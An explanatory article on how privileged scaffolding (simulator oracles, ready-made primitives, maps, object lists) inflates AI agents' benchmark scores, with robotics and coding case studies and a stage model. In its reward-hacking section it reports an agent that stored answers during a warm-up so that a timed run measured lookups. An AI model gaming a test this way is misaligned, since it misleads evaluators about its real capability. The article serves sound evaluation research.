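# Privileged scaffolding in agent evaluations and how it inflates measured capability

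## What privileged scaffolding is and how it changes a score

Privileged scaffolding is help that an AI agent gets in a test but would not get in real use. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools, code or a robot and sees the results of its actions. Researchers test agents on robot arms, websites, code repositories, video games and simulated computer networks, and in each setting someone has to decide how much of the job to do for the agent beforehand. The score then reflects both the model and the help, though people mostly read it as a measure of the model alone.

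*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that control a robot arm by writing short programs. In one version of the instruction "lift the red cube", the program can get the cube's exact position from the simulator. In another, it has to work out the position from a colour-and-depth camera, using vision software that makes mistakes. The arm, the cube and the instruction are the same in both versions, but a success in the first is no evidence that the robot could have found the cube, and a robot in a kitchen has no simulator to supply the position. A component that supplies the correct answer for one part of a task, as the simulator does here, is usually called an oracle.

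### Models, scaffolds and claims

The model is only one part of an agent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model on its own as having no memory across calls and no ability to act. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, runs a loop in which it shows the model the current state, carries out the action the model chooses, and shows it the result. This software determines what the model sees, what it can do, what it remembers and what feedback it gets. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, anyone who evaluates "an agent" is therefore evaluating the harness and the model working together.

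A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. An agent attempts the tasks through a scaffold, and changing the scaffold changes the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Both figures are valid, but a firm that plans to use Claude Code should care about the second. Nothing in Claude Code is privileged for that firm, because the firm will have it too.

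Help is privileged only relative to a capability claim, which is a statement about what a model or system can do and under what conditions. A floor map is privileged help for a robot that will work in an unfamiliar house, but not for one that will work in a warehouse its owner has already mapped. Evaluators can identify the privileged parts of a scaffold only after they specify the deployment conditions, which are the information, tools, time and memory the agent would have in the use the claim is about.

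Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) turn this into a rule in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The evaluator lists the decisions the claim is about and the decisions the scaffold leaves to the model. The claim is interpretable only if every decision on the first list is also on the second. Otherwise, the evaluator can either give the missing decisions back to the model or relabel the score as the performance of the whole system.

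Their own benchmark failed the rule badly. The task was to download records page by page from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit a clean table. The scaffold handled the retries, paging, de-duplication and submission. Two frontier models scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers handed those decisions to the models and checked the submitted records against the true ones, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 on a scale that ends at 1. The scaffold was only partly responsible for the original result, since the original scorer graded the form of a submission and ignored its content. But with the old scaffold, seven models stayed tied under either scorer. The two weakest models scored zero because they failed at the clerical task of writing the records out again, so their scores are weak evidence of how they handle a faulty data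 service.

What counts as noise also depends on which claim is being made. If a model suits one scaffold especially well, that is useful information for someone buying the pair, but a source of error for someone ranking models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 22 benchmarks and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well rankings would hold up under new conditions. Rankings of fixed model-and-scaffold pairs scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84.

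### What a test can hand over

The red cube is an example of help with observation, in which the agent receives a fact about the world that it would otherwise have to perceive or search for. Household robot tests often provide this kind of help. According to *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), the Embodied Agent Interface and ManiTaskGen, two frameworks for testing household agents, supply true object data, which removes most of the exploration from the task.

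Marking the target is a narrower kind of help. The agent may see the whole scene, web page or program, but someone has pointed out the object, button or function that matters, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. In a large codebase, where the flaw might be one line among a million, that search could easily be most of the work.

Tools are another kind of scaffolding, and some do much more of the task than others. Robotics researchers use the word "primitive" for a ready-made function that an agent can call. Fu and colleagues mention one from earlier work that stacks a list of objects in order, which leaves the model little to do beyond naming the objects. A much smaller primitive is a solver that turns a desired hand position into joint angles. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a robotics benchmark, defines levels of help. At the lowest, the agent gets three camera views, the state of the robot,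 basic joint and gripper commands and a solver of this kind, and must handle perception, collision avoidance and every manipulation skill itself. The next level adds planned, collision-free movement. The top level adds a library of skills for locating, grasping, carrying, placing, pressing, pushing and sliding.

The distinction between tools and observations is not always clear. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* describes benchmarks with a "find" command that takes a category of object, such as a cup. Although the command looks like a tool, it works like an oracle because a physical robot has no reliable way to carry it out.

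The remaining kinds of help, which are easier to overlook, are error messages, a signal that the task isn't finished yet, notes from earlier attempts, and more time. Wiedmann and colleagues compared several such choices in one experiment. A coding agent had to find and correctly run a published scientific model, for instance one that estimates the distance of galaxies from images. The agent received one of four levels of information: nothing extra, which model to use, how to load and call it, or a full recipe for the task. The experiment also varied the time limit from 5 to 20 minutes and the size of the language model roughly elevenfold. Information had the largest effect. Extra time helped only when the agent knew enough, or its model was capable enough, to use it. The experiment covered only four tasks and one family of language models, so the order of importance may not carry over to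 other work, but the result is a reason not to treat a hint in the prompt as a minor detail.

A test can also give an agent too little help, which lowers its score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) sorts threats to an agent's score into those that inflate it and those that deflate it, and scaffolds cause both. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 73.4% with a full adapter to the benchmark but 19.1% with a minimal one, so the low score mostly reflects the adapter. In the paper's own comparison, the higher-scoring harness depended on the model, so an evaluator can't assume that a richer scaffold always raises the score.

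The scaffolding gap is an agent's score with the test's scaffolding minus its score under deployment conditions. A positive gap means the test overstates the agent's capability in deployment, and a negative gap means the test lacks something that real use provides.

### Leaked answers and reward hacking

Contamination can inflate a score in a way that looks similar from outside. It occurs when the test questions or their answers were in the model's training data, so the model recalls what it ought to work out. The people running the test didn't add this help, and they can remove it only by using new questions, not by taking tools away from the agent.

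In reward hacking, the agent finds a shortcut that the evaluator did not intend. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a speed test that used the same inputs for the warm-up and the timed run. An agent wrote a program that stored its answers during the warm-up, so the timed run measured how fast the program could look them up. The paper breaks such failures into three linked steps: the test exposes something, the agent exploits it, and the score misleads.

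With privileged scaffolding, the evaluator deliberately gives the agent help and usually describes it in the paper. The agent uses the help as instructed, so an audit for reward hacking will find no misconduct in the transcript. The problem arises later, when someone quotes the score without the conditions that produced it.

Shao and colleagues start from the principle that a score supports a capability claim only if success still requires that capability. The principle still applies here, because exact cube positions make perception unnecessary whether a designer supplied them or an agent found them in a file. The two cases differ in whether the evaluator intended the agent to have the positions, so they need different fixes. An evaluator can block access to a file the agent wasn't meant to read, but if the help was intentional, the evaluator has to remove it or narrow the claim.

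### The stage model

To see how much an oracle can add, cut a task into stages. A robot that has to put a cup in a sink must see the cup, plan a route, reach the cup, grasp it and release it in the right place. If any stage fails, the task fails. Write r for the success rate of a stage. End-to-end success, the share of tasks the agent completes when it must do every stage itself, is then the product of the rates:

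end-to-end success = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

An oracle sets one of these rates to 1.

If a task has five stages and an agent succeeds at each with probability 0.8, it completes the whole task with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33. If the scaffolding supplies two of the stages, the score rises by more than half, to 0.8³ = 0.51, though the agent hasn't improved. The difference between the two scores, 0.18, is the scaffolding gap.

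The score rises by a factor of one divided by the rates of the supplied stages, here 1 / (0.8 × 0.8), or about 1.56. So the help is nearly worthless to an agent that was already good at the supplied stage, and worth a lot to one that was bad at it. At a stage rate of 0.99 an oracle adds about one percent to the score. At 0.2 it multiplies the score by five. Because of this, an oracle can reorder models as well as lift them. Take two models and a task with two stages:

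| | Perception | Planning | End-to-end success | Score with oracle perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

Model A is the better choice for a robot, even though model B easily wins the benchmark. The gap between oracle score and end-to-end success is 0.05 for A and 0.48 for B, so applying the same discount to both scores would not reliably correct their order. Oracle scores also distort trends. If planning improves from 0.5 to 0.9 over several years while perception stays at 0.4, the oracle score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but end-to-end success rises only from 0.20 to 0.36.

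Recommender systems provide an extreme real example. They aren't agents, but they have two clearly separate stages, retrieval and ranking. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (Wang, 2026) examines language models that reorder a shortlist of products for a shopper. Some published tests guarantee that the right product is on the shortlist. In a working system, a retrieval step has to put it there, and on three Amazon datasets realistic retrieval failed to do so for 92–98% of users. A reranker can't promote a product that isn't on the shortlist, so its ranking score can't exceed the share of shoppers whose product is included. Without that guarantee, the score fell by 92–95%, and no reranker that Wang tried significantly beat a simple baseline that costs almost nothing to run.

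### Where the product rule breaks

By the chain rule of probability, the product of the stage rates equals the overall success rate if each rate measures success at a stage given success at all the earlier ones. The assumption that an oracle for one stage leaves the other rates unchanged is doubtful.

Cases that are hard for one component tend to be hard for the others too. Suppose a robot sees only the big objects in a room, which are half the total, and grasps 90% of them. It can't see the small ones, but would grasp only 30% of them if it could. Its end-to-end success rate is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. With oracle perception it tries to grasp everything and scores 0.60, not the 0.90 that the product rule predicts. An evaluator who estimates the end-to-end rate by multiplying the oracle score by the perception rate gets 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 instead of the true 0.45.

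Stages also adapt to each other's mistakes. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a system that captioned photographs in three stages. A detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model built sentences from the words without seeing the picture, and a reranker chose the best sentence. Crowdworkers acted as human oracles by correcting the output of one stage at a time. For one photo, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model assigned such a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses that it wrote about a person instead. An oracle can therefore lower a score. When two stages are entangled, correcting either one alone may do nothing, even though correcting both would help a great deal.

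Unlike a captioning pipeline, an agent can try again. In multi-turn tests by Fu and colleagues, agents often recovered from crashed programs and unstable grasps. If the agent in the five-stage example notices every failure and gets one more try at each stage with the same chance of success, the success rate of each stage rises from 0.8 to 0.96 and end-to-end success rises from 0.33 to 0.82. An oracle for two of the stages then adds only 0.07. Real agents don't notice every failure, and some failures, such as a smashed cup, can't be retried. Noticing a failure may also depend on feedback that the test supplies but real use won't.

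Errors can also lead to more errors. Under the product rule for identical steps, a success rate of p per step gives pᵗ after t steps, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that real models depart from this. Its deliberately simple task was to look up the numbers that go with certain words and keep a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, was near perfect on the first step, yet by the fifteenth turn fewer than half its runs were still free of mistakes. Planting errors in the record of earlier turns lowered accuracy on later turns further. An oracle for an early stage therefore helps such a model both directly and by keeping errors out of its record, so the gap is bigger than the product rule suggests. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering, so it is probably a smaller worry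 for current agents.

Some data support dividing an agent into stages. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) examined agents that follow verbal directions through a building. Replacing the faulty stage's output with the correct output repaired between 81% and 97% of failures, with lower rates for perception, memory and planning than for the final decision. These rates somewhat overstate how well the division into stages works, because the study's own tool had already traced each of these failures to a particular stage.

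### Why evaluators use oracles anyway

Researchers often supply an oracle deliberately, to isolate one ability. Sinha and colleagues wanted to know how long a model can carry out a plan without making a mistake, so they supplied the plan and all the knowledge needed to carry it out. If the models had also had to plan, a mistake at turn 40 could have come from either the plan or its execution.

Oracles are also useful for diagnosis. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), which concerns agents that build up memories over a long deployment, replaces parts of the memory system with oracles, one after another. If retrieval is perfect, any remaining failure must come from what the agent wrote down or how it used that information. If the agent is given the right evidence directly, a wrong answer means it failed to use that evidence. The paper treats the results as evidence of which stage may be at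 fault, not as an exact causal breakdown, which seems right given the interactions above.

Money is one reason teams use privileged scaffolding. A team that studies planning may not want to build and maintain a vision system. Nushi and colleagues used human corrections because a better component would have taken months of engineering, and they learned from the corrections where to focus that work. Correcting the detector improved the system by 18%, the language model by 3% and the reranker by 27%. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

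The most common defence of an oracle score is that it sets an upper bound. Fu and colleagues justify their exact-position version by arguing that if a model fails even when given the cube's position, poor perception can't be the cause. The argument is sound as long as the oracle doesn't cause a later stage to fail, as it did with the teddy bear. But with an upper bound of 74%, the true figure could be 70% or 7%, so readers also need some idea of how far below the bound it lies.

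*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for household planning in simulation, partly measures how much a perfect object list raises scores. It gives agents a perfect list of visible objects, with the stated aim of isolating reasoning and memory, and then tests them with objects deliberately left out. On a subset of 45 tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 74.0% of the time with the perfect list, 72.0% with a fifth of the objects missing and 64.0% with two fifths missing. The first drop is about one task, so it could be chance. The second looks real, and it was largest on long tasks, where missed objects add up. A working detector would also make other mistakes, such as reporting objects that aren't there, so even the 64% is a guess at how often the agent would succeed with a camera.

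## Household robots given maps, exact positions and object lists

A household robot has to know where it is, where it can go and what is around it, and a simulator can supply all three perfectly. Researchers were removing this help from navigation tests by 2020, so household robotics has a longer record than most fields of how much such help raises scores. The scores from before 2025 come from models that are long out of date, but comparing results with and without the help still shows which kinds mattered and why.

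### Directions on a graph of viewpoints

In vision-and-language navigation, an agent follows written directions through a building it has never seen, such as "walk past the sofa, turn right and wait by the fridge". The original version of the task used panoramic photographs from about 117 points in each building. The simulator connected these viewpoints in a graph, linking two wherever there seemed to be a clear path between them. To move, the agent picked a linked viewpoint, on average 2.25 metres away, and the simulator showed it the panorama from there.

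Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Beyond the Nav-Graph* that the navigation graph tells the agent the layout of the building, that movement along a link never fails, and that the agent always knows its exact location and heading. They rebuilt the task in continuous 3D models of the same buildings. Their agent had one forward-facing camera with a depth sensor, and could only move forward 25 centimetres, turn 15 degrees or stop. A route of four to six hops became about 55 actions, and the agent could now get stuck on furniture. The best agent reached the goal 32% of the time in new buildings.

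To compare their agent with the older ones, Krantz and colleagues converted its paths into hops on the graph and entered them on the original leaderboard. The main measure was success weighted by path length (SPL), which counts a failed run as 0 and a successful one as the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route the agent took. Their agent scored 0.21. A graph-based agent with a similar architecture scored 0.38, and the best one scored about 0.47.

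The graph accounts for only part of that difference. About a fifth of the original routes are impassable in the 3D models, and some paths convert badly. Krantz and colleagues estimated that these effects lowered their agent's score by about 0.10, but adding that back would still leave it well behind. Their agent also had a narrower view than most of the others, which saw full panoramas.

Untrained scripts offer a cruder comparison. A script that picks a random direction and walks straight ahead, with no camera and no instructions, succeeded 16.3% of the time on the graph. A similar script succeeded about 3% of the time in the continuous version. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, but most of the difference arises because an agent on the graph can't walk into a wall.

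### The same directions on a real robot

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Anderson, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) put a graph-trained agent on a cheap wheeled robot in an office it hadn't seen before. They also scanned the office and built a simulated copy to test the same 111 instructions in both places.

| Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Simulated office, high-quality camera | 55.9% |
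| Simulated office, images from the robot's camera | 52.0% |
| Real office, with a prior map and the graph | 46.8% |
| Real office, with neither | 22.5% |

Roboticists call the drop in performance from simulation to the physical world the sim-to-real gap. Of the 33.4 percentage points lost here, 24.3 came from removing the map and the graph, and only 9.1 came from the worse camera and the real building.

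With the map, the robot covered 1.3 kilometres of routes without a collision or a failed hop, so the simulator's assumption of reliable movement between known points was fair. Finding those points without the graph was harder. A learned model had to suggest where to go next using a camera and a laser scanner, and it sent the robot towards a spiral staircase and missed narrow gaps between bookshelves. Anderson and colleagues attributed most of the drop to these suggestions, but they removed the map and the graph together and so couldn't measure the effect of each separately.

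The 46.8% figure is the relevant one for a robot that works in one office, where someone can mark the viewpoints once, while the 22.5% figure is the relevant one for a robot on its first day in a new home.

More recent work mostly avoids the problem by never supplying the graph. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2026) describes a robot that steers like a car and runs an agent trained on the continuous version of the task. After some fine-tuning on real-world data, its SPL was about 19% lower in a real building than in simulation. In the no-map test by Anderson and colleagues, SPL fell by 59%. The robots, buildings and training all differ, but one would expect a smaller drop when the agent never had the graph in simulation.

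### Exact position

In point-goal navigation, a simpler task, the agent has to reach a set of coordinates, such as five metres ahead and two to the left. In 2019 Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent with DD-PPO, a large-scale reinforcement learning method, and it solved the task almost perfectly in simulated buildings. But the simulator gave the agent its exact position and heading at every step, and GPS does not work well enough indoors to give a real robot the same information. Scores fell sharply in later tests without this information and with noise added to the agent's camera and movements.

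Partsey and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, traced the drop in performance mainly to the missing position sensor. They recovered most of it by training a network to estimate the agent's movement from successive camera images. The gap was real, but it was a temporary engineering problem. A measurement of a scaffolding gap can therefore be badly out of date a few years later, once someone builds the missing component.

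Those results come from simulation, with simulated noise. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet et al., 2022) tested robots on finding household objects in real homes. An agent trained end to end in simulation did far worse there, largely because real images look different from simulated ones. A modular system, which built its own map and planned on it, still performed well. Simulated images unintentionally inflate an agent's measured capability in much the same way as deliberate help does.

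Outdoor robots often lack both a full map and a reliable position. *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues, 2025) reports that robot planners built on language models usually start with a nearly complete map. The paper's planner, SPINE, used GPT-4o and started with at most a partial map, which it extended as the robot explored. A ground robot completed 12 of 14 missions over distances of roughly 100 metres to a kilometre. In two of the 12, a person briefly took control after the robot failed to detect an obstacle, so it finished 10 unaided. Lost communication and drifting position estimates caused the two failures.

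### Object lists and ready-made skills

A robot that does chores also needs to know what objects are in the house. The PRISM benchmark tested this by deleting objects from a perfect list. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) replaced the simulator's list with one that a perception system built from camera images.

PARTNR is a set of 100,000 household tasks that a robot and a simulated human carry out together in 60 simulated houses. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B in the main tests, reads a text description of the known rooms, furniture and objects, then chooses skills such as "navigate", "pick" and "place". The skills can be oracles that use the simulator's information, or neural networks that sometimes fail.

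| Source of the description | Skills | Tasks completed | Average simulation steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Oracle | 73% | 3,295 |
| Simulator | Learned | 57% | 6,495 |
| Cameras | Learned | 30% | 12,491 |

The planner is the same in every row, but the success rate falls by more than half. The perception system missed objects, labelled shelves as tables and put furniture in the wrong room. The planner rarely recovered from these errors because its only input was the text. Chang and colleagues suggested that models that take the images as input might cope better. Frontier models now do, so their success rate probably wouldn't fall by the same amount.

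The experiment removed the help in only one order, so it did not test the camera-built description with oracle skills. The product rule from the stage model predicts about 38% for that combination (0.73 × 0.30 / 0.57), but planners that recover badly from one kind of error may do worse with two.

Another comparison shows that a success rate doesn't always reflect the value of help. When a single model controlled both the robot and the simulated human, its success rate was 74% whether or not it was told where every object was. But it needed 1,347 steps when it was told, against 2,298 when it had to search. With a tighter time limit, the same help would have raised the score.

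Real people completed 93% of the tasks, though the researchers had already discarded any task that people failed six times. When a person worked with a robot controlled by a language model, the pair completed 91–92%, but the robot did only 16–26% of the work, and the pair took longer than a person working alone. A partner who fixes the robot's mistakes helps it a great deal, so a team's success rate is weak evidence of the robot's ability unless the report also gives the robot's share of the work.

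### The two tracks of the BEHAVIOR Challenge

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge let teams choose between a standard track and an official privileged-information track. Eighteen teams entered, using a simulated two-armed robot to attempt 50 long household tasks, with 200 human demonstrations of each task to learn from. In 2026 the organisers doubled the number of tasks to 100 and kept a single, stricter track. The table follows the challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* for 2025 and 2026.

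| What the robot could use during the test | 2025 standard | 2025 privileged | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and depth cameras, own joint positions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simulator's labels for which pixels belong to which object | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact object positions | No | Yes | No |
| Robot's exact position in the house | No | Yes | No |
| Time limit, as a multiple of the average human time | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

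The BEHAVIOR Challenge ranks entries by Q-score, the share of a task's goal conditions that the robot satisfies, averaged over tasks. On its 2025 *Challenge Leaderboard*, the best standard entry scored 0.260 on held-out tests and fully completed 12.4% of tasks. The best privileged entry had more information but did worse, scoring 0.095 and completing 5.2% of tasks.

This doesn't mean the information was harmful. Only three teams entered the privileged track, and no team appears in both, so the tracks differ in the teams' skill as well as in the information provided. The two leading standard entries also built on π0.5, a robot control model pretrained to act from camera images, which exact coordinates would not obviously improve. And knowing precisely where a cup is does little for a robot that can't reliably pick it up. To measure the information's effect, the same team would have to run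 the same system with and without it.

The standard track also gave robots help, because it labeled camera pixels by object, which no real camera does. The 2026 rules removed those labels and cut the time limit, but scores still rose. The second-place system, which He, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, scored 0.615 on the private test and fully completed 41.2% of tasks. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a score of 0.641 and a full completion rate of 45.4% on the public test instances. Half of the tasks were new, but the team that won in 2025 also raised its score on the original 50 from 0.260 to 0.371, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026). Better models and more training data evidently outweighed any loss from the stricter rules.

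The 2026 version still provides some help. Each test changes the starting state of the objects and the robot, but the teams have 200 demonstrations of each task. The system by He and colleagues is also told which task it is doing and adjusts its timing and grip to suit. This help is privileged only if the results are claimed to extend to unfamiliar chores in unfamiliar homes.

General-purpose language models need less robot-specific training, but their tests on BEHAVIOR tasks often supply part of the plan. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), the agent received still images from successful demonstrations on five of six tasks, including the end of each step and the finished result. He et al. cite a system in which GPT-6 Astra worked from notes prepared from the demonstrations. It completed 37% of the 100 tasks with one attempt at each, using an average of more than 70 million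 tokens and 400 minutes per task. *RoboHarness* (2026) gave its model a human-written procedure for each task, so its score of 0.445 on ten of the tasks from 2025 reflects performance when the steps are already written out.

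## Robot arms programmed by language models, with the help removed in steps

CaP-Bench, the benchmark in the CaP-X paper by Fu and colleagues, tests the same models on the same tasks with eight different combinations of information, primitives and feedback. This makes it closer to a controlled experiment than PARTNR, which removed its help in only one order, or the two BEHAVIOR tracks, which compared different teams.

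In code-as-policy, a language model controls a robot by writing programs. Earlier systems did well, but their designers had given them high-level primitives that made the tasks much simpler, so it was hard to know how much of the success was due to the model.

### One task with two sets of primitives

With high-level primitives, a model can carry out "lift the red cube" in a few lines of code, and most of its job is to put the function calls in the right order. One function returns a good way to grasp the object called "red cube". Another moves the hand there, approaching from 10 centimetres away, and a third closes the gripper. The model then raises the hand.

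With low-level primitives, the program starts from a colour image and a depth image. It sends the colour image to SAM 3, a vision model that outlines whatever matches a text description, and keeps the outline with the highest confidence. A grasp planner then proposes hand positions relative to the camera. The program has to convert these to the robot's coordinates and put each rotation into the format that the joint solver accepts. An error in either conversion sends the arm to the wrong place. The program then solves for the joint angles that put the hand above the cube, moves there, solves for the grasp position, moves to it, closes the gripper and lifts.

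Even the low-level set gives the model a lot of help, since the model doesn't have to recognise the cube, work out how to grasp it or set the joints. This help isn't privileged if the claim is about a real robot, because the same software runs on one. Fu and colleagues used very similar functions on two physical robots.

### The eight tiers

Each tier gives the model a particular combination of help. In the S tiers, the model writes only one program, while in the M tiers it can see what happened and write another.

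| Tier | Object positions from | Primitives | Usage examples | Feedback between turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Simulator | High-level | No | None |
| S2 | Cameras | High-level | No | None |
| S3 | Cameras | Low-level | Yes | None |
| S4 | Cameras | Low-level | No | None |
| M1 | Cameras | High-level | No | Program output and error messages |
| M2 | Cameras | High-level | No | The same, plus a camera image |
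| M3 | Cameras | High-level | No | The same as M1, plus a written description of what changed |
| M4 | Cameras | Low-level | Yes | The same as M3 |

Twelve models were tested, including Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the best available in late 2025. The seven simulated tasks were to lift a cube, stack two cubes, re-stack cubes, wipe up a spill, insert a peg, lift an object with two arms and pass an object from one arm to the other. Each model had 100 trials per task and tier, with a few exceptions. Only models that accept images could attempt M2, and re-stacking was limited to the M tiers because models didn't check the cubes' arrangement before starting.

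For a human reference, seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years' experience programming robots, wrote one script per task and tier with the same primitives. In the single-turn tiers, their scripts succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. But the authors could run a script, read the errors and revise it, while the models had to get it right without running anything. The authors took less than a day for lifting or stacking cubes, and two to three weeks per task for others such as peg insertion and the two-arm handover.

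So debugging accounts for part of the difference between the models and the humans. If a firm would let a model debug its code before deployment, the single-turn tiers leave out a step that real use includes.

### What each step down cost

Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4. According to Fu and colleagues, crashes in the low-level programs explain only part of the fall. The other failures came from programs that ran but did the wrong thing. *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) reports an average S4 success rate of 24% for CaP-Agent0, an agent that Fu and colleagues built from the benchmark's strongest models.

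The change in performance from S2 to S3 probably understates the effect of losing the high-level primitives, because S3 also adds usage examples. Comparing S2 with S4 is cleaner because they differ only in the primitives. No tier combines exact positions with low-level primitives, so the benchmark can't show whether each kind of help matters more when the other is missing.

Fu and colleagues added the examples after open models wrote a lot of code that didn't run, and almost every model did better with the examples. A company could ship such examples with its robot, so they are privileged only if the claim is that a model can learn to use an unfamiliar interface from the documentation alone.

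Programs also take longer to write at the low-level tiers. Gemini-3-Pro needed 6.8 seconds to write a cube-stacking program at S1, 9.6 seconds at S2 and 23.8 seconds at S3.

High-level primitives have a drawback too, because they rule out anything their designer didn't think of. In the spill task, one low-level program prompted a vision model to point at the "brown spill" and used SAM 3 to outline whatever was at that point. If the pointing failed, the program searched for "stain" and then for "brown liquid". A fixed function that returns an object's position doesn't allow this kind of improvisation.

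### Images, descriptions and further attempts

Most models improved at M1, where they could read their program's output and try again. Many added their own checks, such as printing the cube's estimated height to see whether the lift had worked.

At M2 the models also got a camera image after each turn, and they did worse than at M1. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because models rarely see code and images of physical tasks together in training. At M3 a separate vision-language model, Gemini-3-Pro, turned the images into text. It described the scene, then reported after each turn what had changed and whether the task looked finished. The models did better at M3 than at M1 or M2.

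A real robot could have these descriptions, since they come from its own camera. But they make it harder to compare the models that write the code. Some of the twelve can't process images, so their M3 scores depend on how well Gemini-3-Pro interprets images as well as on their own programming.

The M4 results make it hardest to rank the kinds of help by importance. With low-level primitives and repeated feedback, Gemini-3-Pro scored higher than it did with high-level primitives in a single turn (S2), and roughly the same as it did with high-level primitives over multiple turns (M3). The two kinds of help partly substitute for each other, because a well-made grasping function fails less often and a model that notices a failed grasp can try another. Retries reduced the value of an oracle in the stage model for the same reason.

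The simulator doesn't reset the scene between turns, so a model that knocks a cube over has to deal with it, as it would in real use. Trials also take longer. Cube-stacking trials with Gemini-3-Pro averaged 20 seconds at S2 and 114 seconds at M3.

### CaP-Agent0 and its skill library

CaP-Agent0 adds a library of nine ready-made functions to M4. It also collects nine candidate programs at each turn, and another model call merges them into one. In its strongest version, Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each write three of the nine. None of the models gets extra training. Over 100 trials per task, CaP-Agent0 averaged 68.3%. It matched or beat the human scripts on four of the seven tasks, but it never inserted the peg.

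The four-task result compares an agent that can rewrite its program up to five times during a trial with a human-written script that nobody can change once it starts. The comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between the two, but it doesn't show that the agent writes better code than the humans.

The skill library is a harder case. Fu and colleagues took every successful S3 program from all twelve models and all seven tasks, and used Gemini-3-Pro to pick out recurring, task-independent functions. They then tested CaP-Agent0 on the same seven tasks. The simulator's success checks therefore influenced which code the agent was given, and any one model could benefit from code that the other eleven had written.

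The functions themselves seem fairly harmless. Eight of the nine do general geometry, such as turning a depth image into 3D points or converting a rotation matrix to another format, and many robotics toolkits include similar functions. The ninth picks the best grasp that approaches from above, by default within about 37 degrees of vertical. This is a strategy, and it suits a table with a few objects better than a crowded shelf.

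CaP-Agent0 also did well on two tasks that weren't used to build its library. In simulated homes from BEHAVIOR, it picked up a radio in 56% of 25 trials and a soda can in 72%, compared with 24% and 32% for a single-turn S3 program. Human-written scripts succeeded in 36% and 72%. The comparison with S3 changes the library, the feedback and the merging of candidates, so it can't isolate the library's effect, but it suggests that the agent's advantage extends beyond the original seven tasks.

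The library probably inflates measured capability only slightly, because a firm could build one the same way if it could tell which runs had succeeded. Building the library from six tasks and testing on the seventh could settle the question.

### LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms. LIBERO-PRO changes those tasks slightly, for example by swapping the positions of two objects or replacing "put the moka pot on the stove" with "put the frypan on the stove". It mainly tests vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. One such model, π0.5, scores about 97% on standard LIBERO but averaged 12.8% on the LIBERO-PRO tasks that Fu and colleagues used.

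When objects moved, π0.5 still succeeded in 98% of trials on some tasks and in none on others. When the instructions changed, it almost always failed. The model seems to have memorised movements that happen to work for some of the new layouts. The fixed layout of standard LIBERO thus had much the same effect as giving the robot the object positions, although nobody intended it as help.

CaP-Agent0 had no LIBERO training examples to memorise, and it coped better with new instructions, but it averaged only 18%. SAM 3 confused a can of alphabet soup with a can of tomato sauce, and the arm knocked over neighbouring objects because it had no planner to avoid them. The tasks differ from the original seven in many ways, so the fall from 68% does not measure the effect of any one kind of help, but it does show that a score on seven tidy tasks is a poor guide to performance on a cluttered table.

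### Help before the test

Fu and colleagues also trained a model with privileged information and tested it without. In this experiment, called CaP-RL, the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was trained on three of the tasks at S1 by reinforcement learning. Exact positions make the training signal cleaner, because a correct program rarely fails from a perception error. At S2, the model's success rate rose from 25% to 80% at lifting a cube and from 4% to 44% at stacking. On a real arm, in 25 trials per task, it rose from 24% to 84% at lifting and from 12% to 76% at stacking. Exact positions didn't inflate these scores, because the model didn't have them during the tests. However, it had been trained on the same tasks, so the scores are weak evidence about tasks it hasn't seen.

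Practice also makes the best-known later result at S4 harder to interpret. In RHO (Robotics Harness Optimization), a coding agent develops a collection of program files over many rounds. It can run the code in the simulator, read the errors and ask what changed in the scene, much as at M4. The finished program then runs under S4 conditions, and no language model rewrites it during the test. Elmaaroufi and colleagues report an average of 70.0%, just above CaP-Agent0, but the two systems are good at different things.

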